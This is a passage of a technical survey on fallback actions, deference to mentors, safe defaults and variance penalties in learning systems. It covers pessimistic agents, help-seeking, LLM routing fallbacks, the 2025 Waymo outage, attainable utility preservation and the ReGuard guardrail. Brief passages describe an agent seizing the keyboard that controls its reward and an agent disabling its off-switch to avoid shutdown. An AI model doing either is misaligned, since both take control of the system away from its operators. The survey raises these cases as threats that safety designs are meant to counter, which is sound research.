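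A system needs enough feedback to learn that the fallback is safe. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, more pessimistic policies were no more likely to ask for help. With 10%, more pessimistic policies were again more cautious, and the effect was even stronger than with the full set. Systems with sparse feedback most need caution but may have too little feedback to learn it, so they are better off if their designers specify the fallback action.

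In the last task, an agent drives a car on a small grid. It earns 1 point for each space forward, and loses 2 points for each space in the ditch and twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, ordinary policies still drove at almost full speed, since driving fast on the road had always been rewarded. The cautious policies slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road.

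The method evaluates every policy exactly, which is possible only because these problems are small. It also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the environment and is unsure only about the rewards.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop that assumption. They describe an idealised agent with a set of world models, each predicting observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also has a *mentor*, a person or a known-safe policy that can choose an action for it.

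At each step, the agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, then picks the plan with the highest such value. Here is an example with three models and two plans:

| World model | Probability | Reward of new plan | Reward of familiar plan |
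|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximised average reward would choose the new plan, which averages 0.68, over the familiar one, which averages 0.57. With β = 0.9, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps models 1 and 2. It values the new plan at 0.2 and the familiar one at 0.5, so it prefers the familiar one. With β = 0.6, it would keep only model 1 and choose the new plan.

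To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model in proportion to their probabilities. It calculates what this mentor would earn in this world and defers if that exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers with 10% probability. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

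In a new situation, the plausible models tend to disagree, so the agent's worst-case value falls and the mentor looks better by comparison. This happens without any step in the procedure that checks whether the situation is new.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove a safety result. Take any event E that has not happened yet, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause it is at least

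1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of a doomsday model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

The proof works because, until E happens, the doomsday model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true model, so its probability never falls relative to the true model's. As long as β is high enough for the agent to keep the doomsday model, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor. Designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. They need only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened, so that the set of models includes the doomsday model.

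However, if w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. The true world and the mentor's policy must both be among the agent's models, and a set large enough to make that plausible is far too large to compute with. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. The safety result also doesn't cover anything the mentor does, so if the mentor causes E once, the agent may cause it again.

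### Whether such an agent ever stops deferring

Early on, almost every action leads to disaster under some improbable model. If β is high enough to keep all these models, every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the agent always defers. When Cohen presented the design on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020), he said it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post in his Alignment Newsletter, wrote that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may always defer, and so be of no use. This worry has some experimental support. Cohen and Hutter cite work from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

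One reply is the theorem, which holds for every β below 1. Each time the mentor acts and the predicted disaster does not follow, the agent can discard the models that predicted it. But the theorem does not limit how long the agent defers, so the agent could defer for longer than anyone would keep using it.

Cohen and Hutter also show that a pessimistic agent can do more than copy its mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin flip, and heads gives twice the reward. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. This is a favourable case, because the mentor keeps demonstrating both actions and the agent never has to try anything new.

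Cohen's third reply is that much less pessimism may be enough in practice. He imagines an agent that has two explanations for its rewards. They depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Under the second explanation, seizing control of the keyboard looks attractive. If the agent keeps both explanations, it judges that plan by the first, under which displeasing the operators would lower its reward. Keeping two leading explanations requires a far lower β than keeping every doomsday model, but Cohen offers this as an intuition, without proof.

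An agent's caution also depends on how it treats actions it is unsure about. Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, a result they call "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing "wouldn't" with "mightn't". Read literally, the new wording also forbids actions that the mentor might or might not take. In an unfamiliar context, that could be nearly every action, so how often the agent defers matters more under the stricter principle.

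### Asking for help when no known case is close

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) quantify how often a system has to ask a mentor for help. They also avoid Bayesian reasoning, which is hard to compute in complex environments. Their system compares each new case with those it has already asked the mentor about.

In each round, the system sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the system never observes this chance. It tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is the probability of surviving all T rounds. This goal is much stricter than keeping the average loss low, because repeating an action that is 99.9% safe 1,000 times leaves only a 37% chance of survival. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival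 minus the system's.

The system can learn from the mentor only if similar cases call for similar actions, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the system faces case x but does what the mentor would do in case x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Even so, their first result is negative. If a system's share of queries goes to zero, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to survive and the system is almost certain not to. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divided into 10,000 sections, L is 1, and there are a million rounds. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies independently from section to section.

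If the system asks 1,000 times, it learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections instead of 10,000, local generalization would require risks so small that the system would have about an 88% chance of surviving. The worst environment therefore has more sections than the system has queries, but far fewer than there are rounds.

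The share of queries can safely go to zero if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. A mentor who gives one output below some cutoff and another above it belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 1. The mentor in the 10,000 sections needs a class with a VC dimension of 10,000, and this dimension grows with T. The inputs must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated on a few values. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that even the cutoff class fails.

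Their algorithm has two parts. The first limits how many mistakes the system makes. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random intervals, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answers. The second limits how dangerous each mistake can be by checking each action before the system takes it. The system finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if that case is too far away.

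Regret and the share of queries then both go to zero, but the speed depends on n, the number of features that describe a case. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of queries shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million rounds, the bound is 10% with one feature and 72% with ten. With ten features, it takes 10⁴² rounds to fall to 10%. These are upper bounds, and a real system may need far fewer queries. But they don't guarantee that a system with many features would stop asking within its working life, so the complaint about Cohen and Hutter's agent also applies here.

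Plaut and colleagues point out that the algorithm uses distances only to find the nearest earlier case, so in practice an existing detector of unusual inputs could supply them. The detector must then identify unfamiliar inputs correctly. If it places the letter o next to the digit 0, the system will treat the letter as familiar and act. Some such assumption seems unavoidable. They also prove that if any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, no system can learn to act safely on its own, even when the mentor's policy is simple and the inputs are well spread.

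Regret compares the system with its mentor, so low regret is little evidence of safety if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build a system for applications where no reliable mentor exists. An operator who builds one anyway needs a default that is safe without supervision, which is the subject of the next section.

The comparison also gives the system and the mentor the same sequence of inputs, so it ignores how one action changes later cases. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues posed the harder problem, in which some actions have irreversible effects and the system has only one attempt, where it must earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster. They took up this problem in a 2025 extension. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study systems that can abstain, in settings where rewards have no limit. They show that cautious exploration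 can keep regret growing more slowly than time if, among other conditions, cases are drawn independently from one distribution. That condition would fail if the world started producing new kinds of cases.

### Choosing a fallback that is on offer

Recognising an unusual case helps only if the system then chooses the fallback. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this step separately. It studies models that software developers use to route requests by picking one option from a list. Each model received a text, a full list of possible categories, fifteen options for specific categories and one fallback option for the rest. Every text belonged to a known category, so the test measures whether a model follows a fallback rule, not whether it can spot something new.

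Each text appeared in four versions. In two of them, its category had an option of its own, so that option was correct. In the other two, a different category took that place, and the fallback became correct. Xie and colleagues also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, either by listing the categories it covered or by stating that it covered every category without an option of its own. They ran four open models with about 4 billion parameters each on 450 requests to an assistant, 385 banking queries and 500 general questions. The results for the general questions were:

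| Model | Correct when the category had its own option | Correct fallback, categories listed | Correct fallback, defined by exclusion | All four versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | 80.4% | 59.4% | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Kev | 84.2% | 88.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| SemIf | 82.0% | 72.8% | 60.4% | 45.6% |
| JevK5 | 82.8% | 57.8% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

(The first column of results is for the version that listed the fallback's categories.)

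Across all three datasets, the share of texts with four correct answers ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%. The models often failed on texts they understood. In a separate task, Intern named the right category for 329 of the 500 questions. On those 329, with the fallback defined by exclusion, it was right 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option and 23.1% of the time when the fallback was correct. When told the category, JevK5 made no mistakes if the category had its own option, but under the exclusion wording it chose the fallback in only 14.8% of the cases that called for it. Kev, by contrast, handled both assignments correctly at least 98% of the time when given only the category of each banking query.

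Xie and colleagues also gave the models a rule very close to Chow's. A model could answer with a fast system or defer to a slower, better one. It received quality estimates for both, the extra cost of deferring and a weight λ on that cost, and had to defer whenever

quality of slow system − λ · cost > quality of fast system.

Suppose the estimates are 0.9 and 0.7 and the cost is 0.1. The model should defer at λ = 1, since 0.8 exceeds 0.7, but not at λ = 3. None of the four models made both choices correctly on any question, and two never deferred. When Xie and colleagues supplied the results of the arithmetic, Kev and JevK5 got every pair right, while SemIf got fewer than half. Models can also defer when they shouldn't. In a test where deferring brought no benefit, Intern never deferred under one wording of the rule but deferred in 32 of 64 cases under an equivalent wording.

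These models are small, and larger ones may follow such rules better. For models like these, an operator could ignore the option the model picks and apply a threshold to its scores instead. Thresholding raised Intern's rate of correct fallbacks on the general questions from 22.6% to 75.6% under the exclusion wording, but it also raised unnecessary fallbacks from 1.4% to 20.6%. With a separate threshold for each question, Intern's scores could have produced four correct answers for 359 of the 500 questions. A single threshold for all questions could do so for at most 205, because the score at which the model should fall back differed between questions.

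Moving the fallback decision from the model to ordinary code worked better. Intern only named the category, and the code looked up whether that category had its own option. This gave the correct result under both assignments for 65.8% of the questions, compared with 21.0% when the model chose under the exclusion wording. The remaining errors came from Intern naming the wrong category. When the correct category had its own option, these mistakes led the code to send 22.8% of the questions to the fallback unnecessarily.

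## What makes a default safe

An unnecessary fallback does little damage if the default is harmless, and every rule so far assumes something of the kind. But a default can be "safe" in four separate senses:

- The operator knows its mean reward.
- It is available in every context.
- It does no severe harm in any context.
- Switching to it midway through a task is safe.

The first condition, that the default's mean is known, is the easiest to relax. Not knowing it adds only a little to Conservative UCB's regret, and Li and colleagues' per-episode method doesn't require the default's value at all. The other three conditions concern particular contexts and moments, so a default can be unsafe even when the operator knows its mean exactly.

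### How an average conceals harm

Suppose a default scores 0.6 in 49 of 50 equally common contexts and −10 in the last. Its average is 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.388, so a system that compares averages would choose it over an output that scored 0.35 everywhere and never hurt anyone. A constraint on losses relative to the default would not rule it out either, because a policy that copies the default has no such losses.

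The average over all cases is also the wrong one to check, because the system doesn't fall back at random. If it falls back in 10% of cases, and these include every case from the harmful context, that context makes up a fifth of them. The default's average in the cases where it is used is then 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.52. A cautious system falls back most often in unusual contexts, where there is also the least evidence about how the default performs.

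Sparse feedback can hide the problem. At Cider Chat's rating rate, 10,000 cases produce 60 reports, and there is a 30% chance that none of them comes from the harmful context. If none does, the operator would estimate the default's mean at about 0.60. To show with 95% confidence that severe harm occurs in fewer than 1% of cases in a context, the operator needs about 300 harm-free reports from that context. Covering 50 contexts takes 15,000 reports, which would require 2.5 million cases at the same rating rate.

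### A harmful case for each kind of default

Doing nothing is the most obvious default, and it suits a cleaning robot but not a system driving a car on a highway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the car will probably crash if the system does nothing. The same is true if the system has just taken over from a human driver, since the car is already moving.

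Refusing an output does not stop the process around it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) simulates a shopping agent that has a fixed number of steps to get a cart under budget before checkout. A guardrail that blocked the agent's changes would leave the user with an order they could not afford.

Asking a person works only if someone can answer in time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a remote check before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced others to swerve around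 them. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

The requests arrived together because they had a common cause. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Twelve people can answer 1,440 requests an hour, which is enough. If each car starts asking five times an hour, the queue grows by 3,560 requests an hour, and a car that asks at the end of the first hour waits about two and a half hours. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing over a case, but here the penalty depends on how many other cases the system hands over at the same time.

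A default that is safe for one car, such as stopping to wait for an answer, may be unsafe for a fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders after an earthquake or a fire. The cars can also block one another. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

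Imitating past behaviour can fail if the log omits the reasons for it. Imagine a drug that helps most patients but is dangerous for the 2% who are allergic to it. The doctors ask about allergies and withhold the drug from those patients, but nobody records the answers. The log shows only that 98% of patients received the drug. A system that copies this frequency gives it to 98% of the allergic patients too, harming nearly 2% of all patients where the doctors harmed none. (A quantilizer that used these copied frequencies as its base distribution would start from the same harm.)

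The best fixed action is no safer in this example. If the drug has the best average result, the rule gives it to everyone, including the allergic patients.

### The reference action in attainable utility preservation

Some methods use the default as a reference point for measuring side effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) for agents whose reward function may be wrong. AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main goal, and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing.

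Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ be the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the specified reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues use λ = 0.67 by default. Here is an invented example with three auxiliary goals:

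| Situation and action | Specified reward | Attainable for the three goals | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse: do nothing | 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 0 |
| Warehouse: push a crate into a corner | 1.0 | 10, 2, 1 | 0.69 |
| Warehouse: go around the crate | 0.9 | 10, 8, 5 | 0.87 |
| Highway: do nothing and crash | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Highway: steer | 1.0 | 10, 8, 6 | −3.69 |

In the warehouse, the penalty makes the agent go around the crate, although nobody told it that trapped crates are bad. On the highway, the same formula penalizes steering more than crashing, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, however much harm it does, and preventing that harm counts as a large impact.

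The penalty uses absolute changes, so it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because staying on only increases what an agent can attain, so an agent that expects its operators to shut it down could otherwise disable its off-switch without penalty.

A side-effect penalty that compares acting with doing nothing must also specify when the period of doing nothing begins. Tests in five small grid worlds compared three reference points. When the reference was the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was already moving, because any change to the world counted against it. When the reference was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. The third reference point, which restarts the period of doing nothing at each step, worked in all five worlds. But all five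 side effects required the agent to act, so the tests couldn't detect harm caused by doing nothing.

The stepwise comparison has another drawback. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither reference point allows useful corrections while preventing perverse ones. They also consider it an open problem to design a safe reference policy for tasks that need continuous control. An expert can sometimes write one by hand, but this takes time.

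*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lets the designer choose a different reference action for each situation. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. Its guarantee assumes that the reference action causes zero loss, meaning no severe harm, in every situation.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based adventure games in which some choices involve ethical violations and there is no explicit option to do nothing. They therefore used the available action with the fewest violations as the reference and counted only violations above that minimum as losses. If the mildest option involves two violations and the agent picks one with three, the loss is 1. This is a fair way to judge the agent, because it can't be blamed for unavoidable harm. But the reference action has zero loss by definition,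 even when every option hurts someone.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a reference action can be hard to specify. They also say that their method, which controls a long-run rate of violations, is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and that true outcomes often arrive only sparsely. An operator with sparse feedback therefore needs another way to establish that the reference action is harmless.

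### Learning to recover instead of refusing

If no simple action is safe everywhere, a system could learn a fallback that depends on the situation. Pandya and colleagues do this for agents built on language models. Their guardrail, ReGuard, starts with a *failure margin*, written ℓ, which measures the distance from failure. In driving, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In shopping, it is the budget minus the cart total. A negative margin means failure. The value of a situation is

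V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

or the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure from now on.

ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each possible next action. Suppose going straight would lead to margins of 6, 3 and −1 metres over the next three steps, even with the best steering afterwards, while turning left now would lead to 5, 2 and 4. The lowest margin is −1 for going straight and 2 for turning left. The monitor blocks any action whose estimate is zero or less, so it blocks going straight. The fallback policy then picks the action with the highest estimate, turning left. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would have allowed going straight.

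Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model as a guardrail for each of three simulated domains. In the first, the guardrail reads a written description of a road and steers a car past two obstacles. In the second, it can remove up to five items from a shopping cart to bring the total under $50. In the third, it gives spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. One version of this driver does the opposite of what it is told unless the advice sounds urgent.

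| Test | Comparison | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, guardrail always steers | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Shopping, 8 starting carts | Three small Llama models | 50–62.5% | 87.5% |
| Advice when needed, ordinary driver | Driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advice when needed, driver who needs urgency | Driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

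The driving result is the most informative. A guardrail with access to the car's true position succeeded 85.2% of the time, so ReGuard lost little by working from text. The shopping result amounts to seven carts out of eight, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training. In the advice tests, Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so these tests measured only whether it could persuade the driver.

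ReGuard was also compared with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, trained on the driving task. LlamaGuard stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger. This gave the lowest failure rate, but only because the run ended before the crash, and a real car moving at speed can't be taken off the road that way. The simulated car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail.

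Replacing the stop with a recovery policy barely helped, even though one of the policies tested succeeded 81.9% of the time when it drove the whole way. The classifier had learned to recognize only actions that would cause a crash at the next step, so it triggered the switch too late for the policy to recover. Whether a default is safe to switch to midway therefore depends on when the switch happens.

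In their work on conservative reinforcement learning, Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. ReGuard does not assume this, but its monitor overestimates the system's ability to recover. The monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's fallback policy would fail.

A learned fallback needs many examples of failed recoveries to correct that optimism. According to the 2025 preprint, training took 400,000 iterations for driving, 80,000 for shopping and 200,000 for advice, and each took between 66 and 150 hours on a single graphics processor. Pandya and colleagues could run that many because a simulator provided the failure margin after every step. They list the need for such simulators as a limitation, since many domains have none.

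Without a simulator, the fallback would have to learn from the same sparse reports as the policy it is meant to replace. Even if one report were enough for ten iterations, the driving guardrail would need 40,000 reports, or 6.7 million cases at Cider Chat's rating rate. Many of those reports would have to come from near-failures, which a system with a good default rarely encounters. The system would also need another default while the fallback learned, and the operator would have to show by analysis that this other default was safe, as engineers do for the simple controller in the Simplex architecture.

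## Penalising variance as a reason to fall back

An operator with a safe default still needs a rule for deciding when the case for another output is too weak. One common rule subtracts a penalty for variance from each output's expected reward. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, trace this *mean-variance* objective to Markowitz, who introduced it in 1952 and whose idea became a standard way to choose investments. If an output has mean reward m and variance v, its score is

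m − ρ · v,

where the risk weight ρ sets how much mean reward the operator would give up to avoid one unit of variance. (Vakili and Zhao attach ρ to the mean instead, so a larger ρ in their paper means more tolerance for risk.)

Let A be the default and B the context-specific output. The system should keep A when m(A) − ρ · v(A) is larger than m(B) − ρ · v(B), which is the same as

m(B) − m(A) < ρ · (v(B) − v(A)).

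The system therefore falls back when B's advantage in mean is smaller than ρ times its excess variance. For example, if B's mean is 0.05 higher and its variance 0.10 higher, the system falls back when ρ exceeds 0.5. If B has the lower variance, its excess variance is negative, so the system may choose B even when its mean is lower.

The value of ρ depends on the units of the reward. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) points out that variance is in squared units. An operator who switches from counting revenue in dollars to counting it in cents multiplies the means by 100 and the variances by 10,000, and has to divide ρ by 100 to keep the same choices.

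### Which variance to penalise

Suppose B has succeeded in both of its two trials in some context, while A has succeeded in 600 of 1,000. Under a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the data, the two outputs compare as follows:

| | A, 600 of 1,000 | B, 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Estimation variance | 0.00024 | 0.0375 |
| Outcome variance at that rate | 0.24 | 0.19 |

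If the operator penalises outcome variance, B scores higher at every ρ because it has the higher mean and the lower variance. If the operator penalises estimation variance instead, A scores higher once ρ exceeds 0.15/0.037, or about 4. Only the penalty on estimation variance accounts for B having had two trials.

The *law of total variance*, which Depeweg and colleagues use to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, explains why the first penalty misses this. The total variance of the next outcome is the estimation variance plus the average outcome variance. For B, that is 0.0375 + 0.15 = 0.1875, so the 0.19 in the table is the total, and the average outcome variance alone is lower. For any yes-or-no outcome with expected success rate m, the total is m(1 − m). The reports affect this total only through m, so two successes in two trials and 74 in 98 give the same total variance.

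With yes-or-no outcomes, a penalty on m(1 − m) often changes nothing at all. The difference between the two scores works out as

(m(B) − m(A)) · (1 − ρ + ρ · (m(A) + m(B))).

The system always chooses the output with the higher success rate if ρ is at most 1, or if the two rates add up to at least 1. In the example with 20 contexts, the rates always add up to at least 1, so this penalty would never change a choice. But at ρ = 4, the system would choose an output that succeeds 20% of the time over one that succeeds 30% of the time, because the first is more predictable.

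Estimation variance matters much more when the system will use the same output many times. Outcome noise partly cancels across cases, but an error in the estimated success rate affects every case. If the system commits to B for N cases, the variance of the total number of successes is 0.15N + 0.0375N². For A, it is about 0.24N + 0.00024N². B's variance is lower for one or two cases and higher for three or more. An operator who penalises the variance of the total would keep A if ρ is above 0.53 for N = 10, or above 0.04 for N = 100. The calculation overstates B's risk if the system receives feedback and can drop B when it starts to fail.

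Depeweg and colleagues tested separating the two kinds of uncertainty on the related task of choosing which data to collect next. They simulated 750 points in clusters separated by gaps, with noise that varied from place to place. Total uncertainty did not identify the gaps, but the estimation part was highest there. Choosing new data by the estimation part led to clearly better predictions on two of three test problems and similar predictions on the third. They also propose a control criterion that lets an expert weigh the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as a fallback rule needs to do.

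### Subtracting a standard deviation instead

A lower confidence bound also penalises uncertainty about the mean, but it subtracts z times the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the table, B's expected success rate stays at 0.75 while the evidence behind it increases.

| Record of B | Estimation variance | A wins if ρ exceeds | A wins if z exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.0375 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
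| 8 of 10 | 0.0144 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| 74 of 98 | 0.0019 | 93 | 5.4 |

Estimation variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation to 1/√n, so a penalty on variance shrinks faster. An operator who penalises variance with ρ = 5 would reject B after two successes in two trials but accept it after eight in ten. An operator who penalises the standard deviation with z = 1.645, the usual one-sided 5% level, would reject B in both cases and accept it only from about 14 trials. In practice, z has the advantages that it does not depend on the units of the reward and that it corresponds to an approximate probability of error.

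Despite its name, *sample variance penalisation* belongs with the confidence bounds. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, propose choosing the option with the lowest value of

average loss + λ · √(sample variance / n).

The square root is the standard error of the average. They penalise it because an option with noisy losses can look good by luck. Suppose one option always has a loss of 0.5, and another has a loss of 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. After 100 observations of each, a system that picks the lower average picks the worse option about 13% of the time. Adding the penalty with λ = 2.5 reduces this to less than 0.1%.

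The penalty can lead to the wrong choice when the noisy option is better. If that option's probability of loss is 0.45, choosing the lower average loss picks it 82% of the time, but the penalised rule picks it only about 7% of the time. In a simulation with 500 options and between 10 and 500 observations, Maurer and Pontil found that the penalty gave a consistent advantage, which they describe as small compared with the best option's loss of around 0.25.

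Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that their method does worse if the better options have larger variances, which they call a somewhat unnatural situation. But this is normal when successes are rare, because below a success rate of 50%, every improvement in the rate also raises the outcome variance. Suppose one headline received two clicks in 100 showings and another received none. With λ = 2.5, the first scores 0.98 + 0.035 = 1.015 and the second scores 1. Lower scores are better, so the system picks the headline that nobody has clicked. At the same click rates, it would switch to the other headline after about 300 showings of each, because the penalty shrinks as data arrive, unlike a penalty on outcome variance itself.

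Very small samples need separate care. B's two successes have a sample variance of zero, so the formula above applies no penalty. The bound from which Maurer and Pontil derive it has a further term,

7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

which equals 8.6 at n = 2 and δ = 5%, far more than the whole range of rewards. They can leave this term out because they judge all options on the same number of observations. A system with unequal counts has to keep it. The full bound is then of little use under sparse feedback. At δ = 5%, it becomes narrower than Hoeffding's bound only after 52 observations for an output that always succeeds, and after about 3,900 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. For success rates between 28% and 72%, it is always wider.

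### Penalising the error of a policy's estimated value

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, apply the same penalty to policies that a system learns from a log. Because importance weighting is less precise for policies further from the default, they choose the policy with the best

estimated reward − λ · standard error of that estimate,

after capping the largest weights.

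In the earlier example with 1,000 reports, the default's success rate was 0.595, with a standard error of about 0.016, and the new policy's was 0.65, with a standard error of 0.064. If both estimates were exactly right, the system would keep the default for any λ above about 1.1. At λ = 1.645, it would need about 2,100 reports to adopt the new policy.

A heavy penalty can instead favour a policy that never takes any action in the log. Such a policy has an estimated reward of zero and a standard error of zero, so its score is zero. The default scores below zero once λ exceeds 38, or 9.4 if the log has only 60 reports. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend keeping λ low enough that the default still scores above zero. They also warn against recording outcomes as positive losses. If each failure is a loss of 1 and each success a loss of 0, a policy that avoids everything in the log appears to have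 no losses, whatever the value of λ.

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, penalise the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and those of the default, which is the policy that produced the log. With no data, the best choice under this penalty is exactly the logging policy. They justify the penalty with a bound on the new policy's true loss, which loosens as the policy moves away from a starting point fixed in advance. In their experiments, the penalty was competitive with the variance penalty, did better on some problems and took less computation. It also beat the standard penalty, which pulls a policy towards random choice, whenever the logging policy was better than random. For an operator who trusts the default, this is a more direct way to build in a fallback than penalising variance.

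### Rejecting a gamble that cannot lose

Suppose an agent with ρ = 0.2 can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The gamble has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so its score is 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8. The agent chooses the guaranteed 0, although the gamble never gives less and sometimes gives more.

A smaller ρ only moves the problem to larger prizes. At ρ = 0.01, the agent rejects a 10% chance of any prize above 111. In general, increasing a reward that is already more than 1/(2ρ) above the mean lowers the score. A system with this objective could withhold an output that works as well as the default for most users and far better for a few.

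*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) gives an example using the *Sharpe ratio*, the mean return divided by its standard deviation. One investment returns −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability, and another returns −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. The second is never worse, but its ratio is lower, at 0.80 against 0.81. An investor who held the second and gave away 0.9 whenever it returned 2.4 would raise the ratio to 0.82.

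*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that subtracting a standard deviation does not solve the problem either. The first gamble has a standard deviation of 3, so the agent refuses it for any z above one third. The same problem arises with estimation variance if the 10% is the probability that an untested output has a mean of 10 instead of 0. A low quantile, such as the one LiSA uses to judge its rules, avoids the problem because an output that is never worse than another cannot have a lower quantile.

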